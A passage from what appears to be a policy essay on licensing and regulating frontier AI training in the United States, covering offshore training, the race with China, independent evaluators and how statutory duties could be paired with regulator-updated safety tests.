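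Developers might move abroad instead. The 50,000 chips would be slow to ship, but the company could send a saved copy of the half-trained model over the internet and finish training it on rented chips in another country. The temporary licence should require permission to send the model abroad. Congress could also make leaving much less attractive by requiring a licence from anyone who sells a frontier model to American customers, wherever it was trained.

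That would not reach a foreign developer with no American business. In September 2026, Trump gave this kind of reason for refusing to slow down, telling reporters that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would stay ahead. Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that America has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. The smaller the lead is, the harder it is to defend a long wait that only American companies observe. An agreement with China would make the wait easier to defend, but only if each side could check that the other was keeping to it.

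A new regulator would have few staff and no settled technical standards. It could begin with what a small office can check, such as whether the declaration is complete, whether the company can stop a run and who has access to the parameters. It would need outside evaluators for harder judgments about a model's abilities. METR already assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices under an agreement made in October 2026, but an evaluator that depends on a developer's consent may hesitate to offend the developer. The regulator should choose the evaluators and charge the developer for their work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release.

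Even a well-staffed regulator's tests would go out of date. OpenAI's own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, show how quickly this happens. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the rules' highest danger level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later it said it needed a broader approach than the rules provided. A test written into a statute would be much harder to replace than a company's internal policy.

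Congress should therefore put the duty in the statute (for example, that a model must not substantially help someone attack a power grid) and let the regulator update the tests for it. OpenAI takes a similar view of policy in general, that governments should adopt the safeguards people agree on now and strengthen them as they learn. Developers would still need some stability, so the regulator could promise not to change a run's tests between checkpoints except in an emergency. Otherwise, a company could train for a month to meet one standard and then fail another introduced the day before the checkpoint.
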